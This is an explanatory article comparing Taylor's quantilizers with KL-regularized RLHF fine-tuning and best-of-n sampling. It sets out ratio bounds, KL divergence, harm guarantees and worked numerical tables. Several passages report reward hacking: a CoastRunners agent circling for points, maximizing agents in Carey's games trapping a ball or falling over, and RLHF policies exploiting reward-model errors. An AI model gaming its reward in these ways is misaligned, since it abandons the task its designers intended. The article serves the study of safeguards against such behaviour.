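# Quantilizers and KL-Regularized Fine-Tuning of Language Models: What Carried Over and What Was Lost

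## Quantilizers, reward models and KL divergence: the terms needed

A quantilizer is an AI agent that picks at random from the best few percent of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 and proved a limit on the harm it can do. Developers later trained language models with a penalty that looks similar. It lowers a model's score when the model drifts from its starting point. People disagree about whether this penalty is quantilization in practice or only resembles it.

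### Goodhart's law

Designers who want an AI system to be useful rarely have a formula for usefulness. Instead they use a proxy reward, a score that a program can compute and that tends to go up when things go well. The program does not compute the true utility, which is what the designers actually want. The difference between the proxy reward and the true utility may hardly matter as long as nobody optimizes the score very hard.

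Goodhart's law says that the gap between a measure and the goal it stands for starts to matter once somebody optimizes the measure. *Lecture 9*, a set of teaching slides on over-optimization, credits the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Hoskin in 1996. In his own 1984 version, Goodhart expected statistical regularities in general to break down when people tried to use them for control.

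A reader's comment on the post *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Good teachers get better scores on average, so the scores carry information about teaching. But any teacher can also teach to the test, which raises scores while students learn less. A head teacher who looks at the results now and then will learn something about the staff, but one who gives the largest bonus for the highest score will mostly find out who drills hardest.

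Optimizing a proxy can go wrong partly because some high scores come from noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a case where the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for value and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an action that scores 10 points above average has an expected true value only 5 points above average.

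That is disappointing but not dangerous, because harder selection still does some good in this case. The teacher example is worse, because the highest scores come from conduct that reduces the true value. *Another view of quantilizers* makes the same point with a paperclip factory. A factory's output usually correlates with its usefulness to its owner, but a factory that produces an extreme number of paperclips is probably bad for the owner. A correlation that holds among ordinary cases gives little information about the extreme cases, where a strong optimizer ends up.

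Reward hacking is the usual name for gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the true utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several examples, including a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program maximized its score by steering in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race.

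### A quantilizer on ten actions

Taylor's proposal starts with a base distribution, which is a list of actions the designer considers acceptably safe, with a probability for each. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests as an example the actions a human might perform, weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from those that remain.

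If ten actions each have base probability 0.1 and q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps the two with the highest proxy reward, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.2, and drops the other eight. The probabilities of the remaining two must now add up to 1, and since they were equally likely to begin with, each rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The density ratio of an action is the probability that the new policy gives it divided by the probability that the base distribution gives it. The density ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for each of the top two actions and 0 for the other eight.

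Under the general rule Carey states, every action ranked above the cut-off gets its base probability divided by q, every action below it gets zero, and an action that straddles it gets the remaining probability. With q = 0.25 on the same ten actions, the top two would each get 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 and the third would get the remaining 0.2. Setting q = 1 returns the base distribution unchanged. As q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer that chooses only among actions with nonzero base probability.

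A quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. A limit like this on the density ratio of every action is a ratio bound. Taylor used it to prove that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

The ceiling matters most for actions that are rare and high-scoring. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the trading plans a human might come up with would crash the market, and that this plan has the highest expected profit. A maximizer would pick it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would pick it five times in a million.

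### How RLHF trains a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by sampling one token at a time from those probabilities. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining makes the model good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks.

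Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of closing that gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then starts from the resulting model, which already follows instructions to some degree. The model that reinforcement learning starts from is called the reference model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is most often an instruction-tuned model like this one, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

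The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a person prefers one answer to the other, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

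Reinforcement learning then begins. The model being trained, now called the policy, writes answers to a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read the answers at this stage, which is why the method scales and why errors in the reward model matter so much. The score is a proxy reward in the sense above, a learned estimate of what people would have preferred.

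A policy that maximizes the score and nothing else can find and exploit those errors. Lambert lists some of the symptoms: repeated text, sudden switches of language, a flood of special characters, followable mathematical reasoning that arrives at badly wrong answers. The common countermeasure is to maximize this instead:

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here E[r] is the average proxy reward over the prompts and the policy's own answers. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. When β is 0, only the proxy reward matters, while a very large β keeps the policy very close to the reference model. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and training a language model on this objective is KL-regularized fine-tuning. In theory, the policy that maximizes the objective gives each answer a probability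 proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), which is known as an exponential tilt.

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers of some recent model families, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes leave it out.

In KL-regularized fine-tuning, the reference model takes the place of the base distribution in Taylor's quantilizer, and the reward model supplies the score. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, call quantilization "a closely related approach" to KL regularization. How closely the two are related depends largely on what the KL term measures.

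### KL divergence, and how an average differs from a ceiling

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy P from a reference Q is the average, over the policy's own actions, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For the quantilizer on ten actions, each of the top two actions contributes 0.5 × ln 5 to the sum, and the other eight contribute nothing because the policy never takes them. The total is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a quicker way to get the same number. When a policy samples from the base distribution but keeps only the results in some subset, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's base probability. The top two actions together have base probability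 0.2, and −ln 0.2 = ln 5.

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(policy ‖ reference) is an average over the policy's actions, so it is large when the policy often does something that the reference model would almost never do. It adds no direct penalty when the policy stops doing things that the reference model does often. If the order is reversed, the quantilizer's divergence becomes infinite, because the quantilizer gives zero probability to eight actions that together have 80% probability under the base distribution.

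For a language model, the action is usually a whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the density ratio is a sum over tokens, which makes it easy to estimate during training. For each token the policy generates, the software subtracts the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the policy. If the reference model gave a token probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.5, the difference is again 1.61, and with β = 0.1 the penalty for that token is about 0.16 points of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which the reward model's score is added once, at the end of the answer, and the penalty is applied at each token.

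KL divergence can also roughly measure how far methods without a KL penalty move from the reference model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one, without further training of the policy. Gao and colleagues give its KL divergence from the reference model as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.81 nats for n = 5 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

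A ratio bound limits the density ratio of every action separately. KL divergence takes one average over all of them. The quantilizer on ten actions hides this difference, because every action it takes has the same density ratio of 5, and so the average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the ceiling. Other policies on the same ten actions pull the two measures apart:

| Policy on the ten actions | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
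|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | 5 | 1.61 |
| 0.65 on the top action, the rest spread evenly | 6.5 | 0.89 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 2.30 |

The policy that puts probability 0.65 on the top action exceeds the quantilizer's density ratio limit of 5, yet its KL divergence is little more than half the quantilizer's. The nine other actions, which it still takes about a third of the time, have density ratios below 1 and bring the average down. If no density ratio exceeds 5, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 5, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. But a KL divergence below ln 5 still allows an individual action's density ratio to exceed 5.

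With ten equally likely actions, the damage is limited because no density ratio can exceed 10. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers, most of them extremely improbable. Suppose a policy matches its reference model, except that one time in a hundred it gives an answer that had a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model. The density ratio of that answer is ten million, but the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, less than a tenth of the ten-action quantilizer's.

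That policy is built by hand, and a penalized objective would produce something like it only if the rare answer's reward were high enough to offset the penalty for drifting from the reference model. How much the objective can raise one answer's probability depends on the range of the rewards as well as on β. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that under a KL penalty the density ratio can be exponential in the maximum reward divided by β. With β = 1, a sufficiently rare answer that scores 10 points, among others that score 0, becomes about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million.

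## What the quantilizer proposal guaranteed, and on what assumptions

Taylor published a forum post on the quantilizer guarantee on 28 September 2015 and another, with a different derivation, on 9 January 2016, according to *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index page on the idea. She wrote the quantilizer paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference, and AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists it among the workshop's papers.

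She wanted to make precise the idea of satisficing, or settling for an action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer is a very effective way to reach almost any target. MIRI's announcement explains that a quantilizer might not do this if people hardly ever hand their decisions over to a maximizer. The base distribution then gives that action a very low probability, and the quantilizer can raise it only so far. Similarly, an agent told to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal disease. A careless proxy reward might rank this plan highly, but the base distribution would give it a very low probability because almost nobody would carry it out.

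### The conservative cost constraint

Suppose every action a has a nonnegative cost c(a), unknown to the designer, that represents harm the proxy reward leaves out. One could define this cost as how much lower true utility would be after the action than after doing nothing, or zero if it would not be lower.

A designer who does not know the costs cannot forbid the costly actions, but can still compare the agent with the base distribution. Taylor's conservative cost constraint is the demand that, for every non-negative cost function c,

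Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ base(a) · c(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a. The 1/q limit on expected harm has to hold for all cost functions at once, including those that put all the harm exactly where the agent most likes to go.

There are infinitely many cost functions, but the constraint comes down to one simple limit for each action: P(a) ≤ base(a)/q. To see why, suppose some action a* broke the limit, so that P(a*) > base(a*)/q. Now pick the cost function that equals 1/base(a*) for a* and zero for everything else. Under the base distribution the expected cost is base(a*) × 1/base(a*) = 1. Under the agent's policy it is P(a*)/base(a*), which is more than 1/q. The constraint fails for this cost function, so an agent that satisfies the constraint cannot break the limit anywhere. (If base(a*) is zero, any cost on a* costs the base distribution nothing and the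 agent something, so the agent must never take a*.)

Conversely, the limit implies the constraint. Multiplying both sides of P(a) ≤ base(a)/q by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the constraint. This works only because costs are never negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

To get the most expected proxy reward within the limit, a policy gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, which is base(a)/q, then does the same for the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The actions it uses have a total base probability of q, so this policy is the q-quantilizer. Any other policy within the limit puts less probability on some higher-ranked action and more on a lower-ranked one. Moving that probability back to the higher-ranked action raises the expected proxy reward, or leaves it the same if the two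 actions tie.

The stock-trading example can put a dollar value on the bound. Suppose the agent's most profitable plan, the one in a million that crashes the market, costs the world $1 trillion. Suppose also that one plan in a hundred is an ordinary blunder that scores badly and costs other people $100 million. Under the base distribution, crashes and blunders then each contribute $1 million to the expected cost of a decision.

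| Agent | Expected cost per decision | Ceiling under the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.000001 | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |

The quantilizers' expected harm is below the bound because they avoid the blunders. It would equal the bound if all the harm were in the actions they keep. The last quantilizer satisfies the bound even though it crashes the market every time.

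Some similar designs don't limit expected harm in this way. Several published algorithms add a bonus for imitating people to the ordinary reward, and Carey shows that this can go badly wrong if the agent then picks the single action with the highest total. When actions are continuous, each individual action has base probability zero, so there is no limit on the expected harm. Giving the bonus more weight changes which action the agent picks, but the agent still puts all its probability on a single action.

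A quantilizer is easy to build when q is not too small, such as 0.01. A program draws samples from the base distribution, scores them, and picks at random among the best fraction q. If q were one in a billion, the program would have to search for good actions instead, and it is not clear how to train it to satisfy a constraint that covers all cost functions. A weaker constraint would cover only cost functions that a model can learn. Developers could then train the cost function and the agent side by side, but the constraint would not protect against harms that the model cannot represent.

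### A worst-case guarantee on true utility

The cost constraint does not tell a designer which q to choose, or whether to run the agent at all. Taylor's January 2016 derivation answers both questions, but the designer has to supply one more number. Write U for the proxy reward and V for the true utility. The designer assumes that U and V differ by at most k on average over the base distribution:

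Σ base(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k

The best policy is then the one with the highest expected true utility under the least favourable V that fits this assumption.

The least favourable V is never above U. An error in that direction would use up part of the allowance k without hurting the agent. So U − V is a non-negative cost with an average of at most k under the base distribution, which is the setting of the cost constraint again. The worst case puts the whole error on the action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is 1/q, the agent loses k/q and can still count on

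E[U] − k/q

Among policies with the same ceiling on the density ratio, the quantilizer has the highest E[U], so the best policy is a quantilizer for some q. If the value is negative even at the best q, and doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should do nothing.

Take ten equally likely actions with proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10.

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed true utility |
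|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.17 |
| 5 | 1 (imitate) | 0.5 |
| 6 | none (do nothing) | 0 |

With k = 0.5, an agent that always takes the top action is guaranteed only 5 points, because the average error of 0.5 could come entirely from an error of 5 on that one action out of ten. Choosing at random among the top three actions lowers the expected proxy reward from 10 to 9, but it also lowers the worst-case loss from 5 to 1.67. As the proxy gets less reliable, the best q rises until the agent does best by copying the base distribution. Copying is also best if all ten actions have nearly the same score, because favoring the top ones would then add risk for almost no gain.

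A quantilizer chooses at random because of this worst-case reasoning. A designer who knew how the errors were distributed could work out the best percentile and have the agent always take the action there. But a small mistake about the distribution can change the best percentile a lot. If the proxy gets worse quickly among the highest-scoring actions, it can be best to exclude those actions, which an ordinary quantilizer never does.

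### What the bound takes for granted

Both derivations assume that costs are non-negative. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later development of the idea, also assumes an unknown non-negative cost whose expected value under the base distribution is at most 1. The bound therefore limits the harm the agent adds but does not protect against the loss of good things that people did without anyone noticing.

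The base distribution also has to have a low expected cost, because the ceiling is a multiple of it. It has to be reasonably competent as well. Consider a robot that makes coffee. If the base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly all of them leave the robot twitching on the floor, and q has to be minuscule before any coffee appears. By then the bound is worthless. If people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 can already do better than they do. (A model trained to imitate those people is a further step away, since it may make mistakes that they would not.)

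A less obvious assumption is that an action does the same harm whether a person or a machine performs it, because the cost function's only input is the action. Suppose the base distribution consists of doctors' replies to patients. "Call me tonight if it gets worse" is good advice from a doctor who will answer the phone, but if a program that can't take calls says it, a patient could be left waiting for help that never comes. The doctors' safety record then does not limit the harm the program could do, even at q = 1, when it copies them exactly.

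Finally, the task must be one at which people already succeed now and then, such as one time in ten. The limit on each action's probability applies to successes too, so a quantilizer succeeds at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution. If people would find a working plan one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of two in a million or less to succeed half the time, and its expected harm can then be 500,000 times theirs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the safe end of this trade-off, where a single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. MIRI reports that Taylor hoped to loosen the trade-off by requiring low impact only within some restricted domain, so that the agent could gain more elsewhere.

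Even for a suitable task, the designer can choose a bad value of q. If q is too large, the agent usually takes mediocre actions, and if it is too small, the remaining actions may all be harmful. If the only way to get a high proxy reward is to do something harmful, no value of q helps much, and the designer needs a better proxy. All of this concerns a single decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

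### When an action can be better than its score

Carey analyzed the case where the proxy reward can be too low as well as too high. He writes true utility as the proxy reward plus an implicit reward I, which is everything the designer left out. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and the designer knows only that I averages at least −k over them. The idea is that if a good teacher leaves something out of the instructions, the demonstrations will show it.

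If I is never positive, this is Taylor's setting, and a quantilizer's implicit reward averages at least −k/q. If I can be as high as c, then c − I is never negative and can serve as the cost. This cost averages at most k + c over the demonstrations, and so at most (k + c)/q for the quantilizer. The quantilizer's implicit reward can therefore average as low as c − (k + c)/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.2, that is −5 when c is 0 and −45 when c is 10. The guarantee is much weaker because hidden benefits in some demonstrations can now offset hidden harms in others, and the quantilizer may keep the harms and drop the benefits.

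If the implicit reward I has no upper or lower limit, no guarantee is left for any q below 1, and only an agent that copies the demonstrations exactly is safe. For example, with the ten equally likely actions and q = 0.2, the top action could have an implicit reward of −1 million and the lowest-scoring action +1 million. These average out to zero over the demonstrations, but the quantilizer takes the top action half the time and never takes the lowest one, so it loses 500,000 on average. More extreme rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large.

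Quantilizers do not give the best guarantee in the reverse case either, where hidden losses cannot exceed c but hidden gains have no limit. A maximizer then guarantees at least the highest proxy reward minus c, and an imitator guarantees at least the average proxy reward minus k. No quantilizer between these two extremes can guarantee more than the higher of these two amounts.

This seems to conflict with Taylor's January 2016 derivation, which also allows the true utility to exceed the proxy. But Taylor assumed that the absolute error is small on average, so a hidden gain of 1 million adds as much to the average error as a hidden loss of the same size, whereas Carey lets gains and losses cancel. Carey's assumption is easier to satisfy, because a designer can more easily believe that people do little net harm than that the proxy is nearly right about most of what they do.

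Taylor recognised that butterfly effects might make most ordinary actions either very good or very bad in the long run. People cannot tell which, but a much more capable agent perhaps could. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour would then be very high, though an equally high expected benefit would cancel it. Her bound would still hold, but it would only limit the quantilizer's expected harm to 1/q times this already high figure. How serious this is depends on the task. If an agent writes short programs that people check before use, it seems reasonable to assume that unseen effects are small or mostly bad. That assumption is much harder to defend for an agent that runs a company.

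### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games. In each one he gave the agent a proxy reward that differed from the true utility.

| Game | Human games recorded | Proxy reward | True utility | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
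| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate the players in those games. He used q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated the players in all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

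The reinforcement learning agents got high proxy reward but low true utility in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them in each. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, while those with larger q were about the same as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. It does outperform the reinforcement learning agents, but it outperforms imitation only in Hopper with q = 0.01.

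The results also do not follow the pattern that the theory predicts. Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games where the implicit reward cannot be positive, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points out that his agents had only a sample from the base distribution and only approximated a true quantilizer. The amount of data may explain part of the result, since the top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, and four games are very little to train a deep network on.

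In Hopper, the players could push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, but the trained agent used the average of the movements its network predicted. It could therefore make a half-strength push that no player could make, and the ratio bound does not cover actions with zero base probability. The experiments are decent evidence that imitating the better demonstrations is safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but they are a weak test of the bound.

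### A maximizer with a few bits of output

Another objection to quantilizers is that the mathematics is correct but the idea adds nothing new. On this view, a quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect maximizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits, which is between six and seven bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = 0.000001. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that approach. If quantilization is equivalent to restricting output, they should not be satisfied with it either.

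Suppose the best strategy that fits into n bits is a certain short program. About one random string of bits in 2ⁿ begins with that program, so the strategy makes up roughly a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of all random strategies. A quantilizer with q that small then picks only strategies that score at least as well. Conversely, the first 2ⁿ or so entries in a fixed list of randomly generated strategies very probably include one in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ. The maximizer can specify that strategy by its position on the list, which takes about n bits. The two agents therefore match to within a small constant number of bits.

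But the strategies on the list need not be random programs. If the base distribution is human behaviour, the list consists of things people would do. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 is then comparable to a superintelligent program that outputs only two bits, which select one of four human-like actions for the robot to perform. However capable the program is, it cannot make the robot do anything outside those four. Picking the best of four samples makes no action more than four times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and the quantilizer has the same limit. The two designs may well be equivalent, but their safety depends on which actions the bits select from.

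The objection is stronger when q is very small. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one human action in a million, and in the trading example, one plan in a million crashes the market.

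## The view that KL-regularized fine-tuning is a soft form of quantilization

Quantilization and KL-regularized fine-tuning are both ways to get as much proxy reward as possible while staying close to a trusted distribution. A quantilizer limits every density ratio, while the KL penalty limits only an average. On the view that the penalty is a soft form of quantilization, this difference matters less than the shared aim.

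The reason for staying close is also much the same. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Simple or random behavior is safe under these conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. For example, a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software would struggle to get even one change accepted if it acted at random, so the grid would keep running as before. They also prove that constraining an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Their result concerns capabilities in general, but quantilizers and KL penalties both let a designer choose how much optimization to allow by setting one number.

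### How the parts correspond

| | Quantilizer | KL-regularized fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted distribution | Base distribution | Reference model |
| Proxy reward | Any score for actions | Usually a reward model's score |
| Setting | q | β |
| Restriction | No density ratio above 1/q | A charge of β for each nat of KL divergence |
| Effect on probabilities | Multiplies the top fraction by 1/q, drops the rest | Multiplies each by exp(r/β), then rescales |

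Lowering q or β makes the policy optimize the proxy reward harder. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes q in terms that also fit β: as the designer turns the knob, performance seems to improve, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF with a penalty on KL divergence is equivalent to RLHF with a limit on it. A designer who wants to cap the divergence at a certain number of nats can look for the β at which the best policy's divergence equals that number.

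The exponential tilt follows from a short calculation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Suppose a designer moves a little probability onto an answer with reward r. Per unit of probability, the expected reward goes up by r and the penalty goes up by β · (ln(density ratio) + 1). At the best policy, moving probability from one answer to another can't help, so the difference between these two amounts must be the same for every answer. This gives

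ln(density ratio) = r/β + constant

and therefore a density ratio proportional to exp(r/β).

The calculation also shows that the KL penalty is soft, in that it sets no limit on the density ratio but penalizes further increases more heavily as the ratio grows. A quantilizer, by contrast, can raise an action's probability without penalty until the ratio reaches 1/q, and cannot raise it further. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, an answer needs to score about 0.07 points more than another to get twice the density ratio.

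The quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward of any policy under the same bound on its probability ratio to the base policy, and the exponential tilt gets the most of any policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) puts RLHF and best-of-n in a single family of policies. Each policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by a non-decreasing function of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For RLHF, the function is an exponential. A quantilizer also belongs to the family, and its function jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

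### Best-of-n keeps the quantilizer's bound

Best-of-n is the method in practical use that most closely resembles a quantilizer. It is popular partly because it is simple. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) mention in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that Meta used it to produce answers for further fine-tuning of Llama 2.

A sampling-based quantilizer that draws ten samples with q = 0.1 is equivalent to best-of-10, because the top tenth contains only one sample.

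Best-of-n also has the same ratio bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produces that answer. If the reference model gives the answer with probability p, then each draw produces it with probability p, and the probability that at least one does is at most n · p. Best-of-n therefore returns any given answer at most n times as often as the reference model does.

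As with Taylor's quantilizer, expected harm is at most n times the reference model's for every non-negative cost function. The proof doesn't use the scores, so this bound holds however wrong the reward model is.

A similar argument works for larger samples. Suppose a program draws N samples and picks at random among the best qN. Each draw is the answer in question with probability p, and if it is, the program picks it with probability at most 1/(qN). Over N draws, the program therefore returns that answer with probability at most p/q, so it satisfies the quantilizer's ratio bound exactly, even though it only approximates the quantilizer's choice of actions.

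Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model, and most answers stay far below that limit. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of an answer as Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a sample from the reference model scores no higher than the answer and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. With n = 10, a rare answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 50 times less likely than under the reference model. Only rare answers near the top become almost ten times as likely.

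The formula that Gao and colleagues give for the KL divergence of best-of-n is easy to derive if scores are continuous. Let u be an answer's percentile, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower, written as a number between 0 and 1. The density ratio of best-of-n is then n · uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Over the answers that best-of-n returns, ln u averages −1/n, so

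KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, though researchers often quote it as exact. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The KL divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets, while the formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and keeps growing with n. The formula is much more accurate for long, varied answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, their bound implies an error of less than 0.0002 nats for n = 10.

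Best-of-n has to draw n answers for every question. Gui and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that it needs only one draw. Training on the best samples alone barely improved the model. Their full method also uses the worst of the n samples, and it reached high win rates while changing the length of answers very little. The best-of-n distribution has a strict ratio bound, but the trained network only approximates that distribution.

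### A comparison at a ceiling of ten

Percentiles also put the methods on one scale. If each answer's proxy reward is its percentile under the reference model, the reference model averages 0.5. A policy's mean percentile is then its win rate, the probability that its answer scores higher than a new one sampled from the reference model.

| Policy | Mean percentile | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Answers below the 90th percentile |
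|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 10 | 2.30 | 0% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 10 | 1.40 | 35% |
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 10 | 1.30 | 37% |
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.037 | 0.963 | 27 | 2.30 | 7% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0.900 | 5 | 1.61 | 50% |

When the density ratio is capped at 10, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward because every answer it gives has a ratio of exactly 10. The other two policies reach this ratio only at the very top of the ranking and often give lower-ranked answers. They stay closer to the reference model on average, but the worst-case limit on harm is the same for all three.

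If the policies instead have equal KL divergence, at 2.30 nats, the tilt has a mean percentile of 0.963, compared with 0.950 for the quantilizer. But the tilt's highest density ratio is 27, so its guaranteed limit on expected harm is 2.7 times the quantilizer's. A designer who worries about a rare disaster that the reward model happens to score highly should prefer the quantilizer. One who mainly wants to preserve the model's general behavior has some reason to prefer the tilt.

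Best-of-10 falls between the two, though much closer to the tilt. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n's win rate is always within one percentage point of the highest possible for its KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, and at n = 10 it is about 0.04 of a point. However, a quantilizer could match the mean percentile of best-of-10 with a lower ceiling on the probability ratio, 5.5 instead of 10.

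Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get even closer to the tilt by varying the number of draws. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. When the two policies have the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. Khalaf and colleagues therefore call the method an approximation to RLHF that needs no training.

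The formula for Best-of-Poisson's density also implies a ratio bound of μ + 1, which is the average number of draws. With ten draws on average, the method has a mean percentile of 0.901, a ratio bound of 10 and a KL divergence of 1.32 nats. Probably the best mathematical evidence for continuity between quantilization and KL-regularized fine-tuning is that a sampling method that obeys a bound like Taylor's can be almost the same as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, provided that the scores are percentiles.

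The KL figures are less informative about how the answers read. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length that the measured KL divergence did not reflect, and they point out that policies with the same divergence can behave very differently.

### Percentile rewards put a ceiling on the tilt

Ordinary reward models do not output percentiles, and their scores can have a long upper tail. If the scores of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential tilt with β = 0.1 raises the average score to 10 and has a KL divergence of 50 nats, compared with 1.30 nats on percentile scores. Its density ratio also has no upper bound, because the scores have no maximum. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of answers, so stretching out the top scores would not change its choices.

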